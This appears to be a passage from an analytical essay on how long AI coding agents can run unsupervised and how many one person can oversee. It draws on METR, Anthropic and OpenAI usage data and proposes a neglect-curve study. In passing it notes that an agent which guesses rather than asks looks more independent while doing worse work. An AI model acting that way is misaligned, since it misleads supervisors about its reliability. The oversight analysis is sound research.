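where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. As an invented example, let *h* be four hours and *b* be 1. The agent then succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. A supervisor who can tolerate one failure in a hundred would have to choose far smaller jobs than the headline figure suggests. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to any faulty ones.

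The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, so an agent might finish a four-hour task in less than an hour. The people METR hires know little about each project beforehand, so an employee who knows the code would probably finish sooner.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who could tell these groups apart would leave the agent alone on the tasks it always completes and not give it the ones it always fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly distinguishes capability,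 being able to succeed at a task, from reliability, succeeding consistently when the task is repeated.

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the newest models reliably. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which it added in December 2025, at nearly five hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Real jobs are usually harder to specify than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when someone judges their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

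Even with better tasks, the time horizon would not give a neglect time, because METR grades only the result. One agent may fail by misreading the instructions in the second minute, and another by breaking something in the last minute. METR scores both as failures, but a supervisor who checked after ten minutes could save only the first job.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Usage logs directly record the time between interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times each turn in Claude Code from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell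 somewhat.

Anthropic compares the longest turns, which had reached about 42 minutes, with METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison is very weak evidence for this. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, so a 42-minute turn could already be close to the model's limit.

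Data on Anthropic's own staff provide better support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They intervened less without getting worse results, although Claude judged each session's success and difficulty.

By the summer, runs had become longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The article gives no times in minutes.

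An agent can reach that ratio without getting any better. Suppose it takes 90 minutes to do a job and stops for 90 prompts, an average of one per minute of work. If a classifier answers 80 of them, the agent stops only ten times in the same 90 minutes of work, or once every nine minutes. Any mistake it makes still comes at the same moment as before, so its neglect time has not changed.

The amount of human attention the agent receives may not have changed much either. A permission prompt interrupts the agent, but a developer who clicks "yes" without reading it has not checked the agent's work, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that this is common. Such a developer was already neglecting the agent long before auto mode removed the prompts.

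### Reliability, trust and inattention

A long run may mean that the agent is reliable, that its user trusts it or that its user has forgotten about it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about running an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou's team gives agents this kind of work when the result has a clear numerical score. The agent can then test whether each change helped, which is a good reason to expect a longer neglect time. But the run was also long because it happened overnight, when an agent that went wrong at 11 p.m. could have kept running until morning.

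The agent's willingness to ask questions also affects the measurement. In Anthropic's data, Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops) or to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that guessed instead of asking would run for longer between interruptions, so it would look more independent even if its work were worse.

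People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, in which experienced users stop approving every step but intervene when something goes wrong.

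This is plausible, but the figures don't rule out a simpler explanation. If experienced users give Claude longer jobs, they have more time to interrupt each turn. Someone who interrupts once every 20 minutes on average will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns, without watching any more closely. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they were correcting Claude or giving it missing technical information, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone.

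Claude classified tool calls on Anthropic's public interface for developers and found some human involvement in 87% of those for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as a job gets longer, so people may supervise least where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

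Activity time, Olsen and Wood's term for how long a machine makes progress after an instruction, depends on the user as well as the agent. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more work from Claude for each instruction. An expert and a beginner using the same model may have different neglect times because the expert's instructions leave fewer gaps for the agent to fill.

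### An example of fan-out with coding agents

In a hypothetical case, an agent works for 30 minutes on each instruction, and its supervisor then needs six minutes to review the result and give it the next job. Olsen and Wood's formula gives a fan-out of 30 / 6 = 5. The supervisor needs six sessions to keep five agents working, because one session is always under review.

If the agents become twice as fast but each review takes as long as before, each agent works for only 15 minutes and the fan-out falls to 15 / 6 = 2.5. The supervisor still handles ten jobs an hour. As with the faster robots at Brigham Young, doubling the agents' speed doesn't get more jobs done if the supervisor was already busy all the time.

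Giving the faster agents jobs twice as large restores the 30-minute runs. If the review still takes six minutes, the fan-out is 5 again and the team does twice as much work. But if twice as much code takes twice as long to review, the fan-out stays at 2.5 and there is no gain. The team's output depends on how much finished work the supervisor can check per minute, which a faster agent doesn't increase by itself.

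In practice, agents finish at irregular times, so two may stop at once, while at other times the supervisor has nothing to review. Returning to a job also takes time, because the supervisor has to remember what they asked for and what the agent had done. The table adds both effects for a supervisor with six sessions, using a standard queueing model in which run times and review times vary randomly around their averages. The nine-minute rows include three minutes for regaining context.

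| Average run | Human time per job | Agents working at once | Average wait before review | Jobs finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 6 min | 4.0 | 9 min | 8.1 |
| 30 min | 9 min | 3.1 | 19 min | 6.2 |
| 15 min | 6 min | 2.4 | 16 min | 9.7 |
| 15 min | 9 min | 1.7 | 30 min | 6.6 |

The queue alone reduces the number of working agents from five to four. When the time the supervisor needs to regain context is included, the number falls to about three, and doubling the agents' speed then adds less than half a job an hour. Regaining context may take longer than assumed here, since a supervisor is likely to forget more about a job that has waited half an hour.

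The supervisor in the first row is busy 81% of the time, which is above the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance suffers. With four sessions instead of six, the supervisor would be busy 60% of the time and have three agents working on average.

### People who run several agents

If review time sets the limit, people should run more agents when the work is quick to check. Willison's account of his own work in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025) fits this prediction. He was sceptical of parallel agents at first because he found it hard to keep up with reviewing even one agent's output. He still reviews only one significant change at a time, but he runs other agents at the same time on tasks that need little checking, such as trying out an unfamiliar library in throwaway code or fixing a warning in the tests. He also finds code quicker to review if he specified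 it in detail himself, because he already knows what it is for and how it should work.

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz in *New trend* that he now runs parallel agents less often because there is only so much his mind can review. Orosz had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers, who are used to reviewing several people's work and recovering from interruptions. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. These are individual accounts, and none measures whether the finished software was better or worse.

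OpenAI's usage data cover far more people. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) recorded the highest number of Codex agents each user had running at once during a week of June 2026. Two agents counted as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

| Users | Never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% |
| Accounts belonging to other organisations | 67.4% |
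| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. A peak of five is a weaker measure than a fan-out of five, because a person could run five agents for half a minute and only one for the rest of the week.

The large gap between OpenAI and everyone else suggests that review time was not yet limiting most outside users. OpenAI's staff can use Codex without restrictions, and the company trains and encourages them to use it. Johnston and colleagues also point to differences in access to files, skills and arrangements for review. An outside user who pays for each extra agent, or has only one job to do, may run just one agent despite having enough attention to supervise more.

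The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. Nobody can watch an agent for 24 hours a day, so much of this work must have gone unobserved as it happened.

### Waiting agents and unread output at Anthropic

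Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), has the most direct evidence about attention. It reports that AI agents' interactive hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August 2026, and that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

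The six-to-one ratio is hard to convert into a fan-out because the result depends on what counts as an agent hour. If agent hours cover only time spent working, each employee has an average of six agents at work. If they cover whole sessions, 80% of which is waiting, only about 1.2 agents are at work.

A queue for human attention would produce this much waiting, but so could other things, such as sessions left open over lunch, which count as waiting even if their users have no further use for them. The waiting may also matter little, because an idle agent, unlike an aircraft circling over a threat area, does no harm unless someone needs its result. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

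The amount of output is stronger evidence. Hochstein quotes the study's estimates of how long one person, reading 250 words a minute, would take to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Team | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the agents' output. Much of it doesn't need reading, since an agent writes many notes and commands on the way to a small change in the code. But if the need for careful review limited the number of agents, engineers would have stopped adding them long before this point. They seem instead to have changed how they review, by checking a selection of the output, relying on tests or handing the review to other agents.

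The study counts some of that effort as "meta-work," which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and the infrastructure team had the highest share at 29%. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews and building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Because the 22% is a share of sessions, not working hours, it excludes time spent reading code without Claude's help and could miss much of the time people spend supervising.

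Agents are poor at signalling how urgent their requests are. One engineer compared them to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as worried as one who has cut a finger. The engineer therefore has to look at each request to find out whether it matters. Olsen and Goodrich counted choosing which robot to help as part of interaction effort, and with AI agents this part grows with every agent added.

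The evidence suggests that review time limits how many agents a person can supervise carefully, but doesn't stop them from running more. Beyond that limit, the supervisor either leaves agents waiting or checks less of what they do. Counting running agents doesn't show how many are supervised well, because someone running five may be neglecting three.

### Measuring a neglect curve for agents

To find out how long an agent can be left alone, researchers would need to measure how the quality of its work changes with the time since a person last attended to it. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for AI agents. Anthropic measured how long agents run but not how their work changes during a run, and METR measured success against task length. The closest result may be from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which measured how quickly a clarification loses its value as a task progresses.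 This shows how the value of a supervisor's input depends on its timing, but only for information the agent lacked from the start.

A proper test could adapt the method of Crandall and colleagues, who locked people out of controlling a robot for a random time. With a coding agent, researchers could do more, because they can save a complete copy of the work at any moment. The test might go as follows:

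1. Give the agent a realistic job and let it work without any human input.
2. Save a copy after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes.
3. Have experts who don't know how old each copy is estimate how much work remains.
4. In a separate set of runs, bring a supervisor back at a randomly chosen time and measure how long they take to put the job back on course.
5. Repeat this for many jobs and report each kind of job separately.

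The remaining work corresponds to the robot's distance from its target. In an invented example, a job needs four hours of expert work at the start. After the agent has worked for 20 minutes, three hours remain, and after 40 minutes, two and a half. After 80 minutes, the remaining work has risen to three and a half hours, because the agent has built on a mistake that someone will have to remove. If the designer requires that an agent not add to the remaining work, the agent's neglect time on this run is between 40 and 80 minutes.

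The curve also must not count finished jobs as failures. An agent that completes its work in ten minutes makes no progress after that, so researchers could follow each run only until it finishes, as medical studies do with patients who leave a trial early. They should also count serious accidents separately, because average progress will still look good if 99 agents do excellent work and one deletes a database.

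The result has to include the supervisor's time, which is difficult to observe. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses the messages people type to estimate how long they spend working with Claude Code. In advanced setups, messages that one agent writes to another may be mistaken for a person's, although a check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. It is also hard to tell from a typed message how long its author spent reading beforehand. Researchers in a laboratory could record what is on the supervisor's screen, but they would still have trouble distinguishing thinking from daydreaming, as Olsen and Goodrich did in their work with robots.

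Such a study would be expensive, because it would need about 400 runs for each kind of job to estimate the share still on course to within five percentage points. If experts spent 15 minutes on each of five copies per run, the grading alone would take 500 hours. The curve might also be out of date within months, as new models replace the one tested. Faster models could shift a curve measured in minutes, so it would help to report neglect tolerance in actions too. Two agents that both go wrong after 60 actions have the same neglect tolerance in actions, even if one gets there in ten minutes and the other in 30.

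A developer can make a rough estimate for their own work more cheaply. They would note when each agent made its first serious mistake, using the log or the version history, and count the running time only up to that point. Suppose the agents ran for a total of 20 hours by this count and made ten such mistakes, or one every two hours. If mistakes are equally likely at any time, the chance that an agent is still on course after *t* hours is

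e^(−t/2)

which is 78% after half an hour and 61% after an hour. A developer who wants at least an 80% chance should return after about 27 minutes. With only ten mistakes, the true figure could easily be half or twice as long. The estimate also includes only the mistakes the developer found, so one who reviews carelessly will conclude that the agent can safely be left alone for longer.
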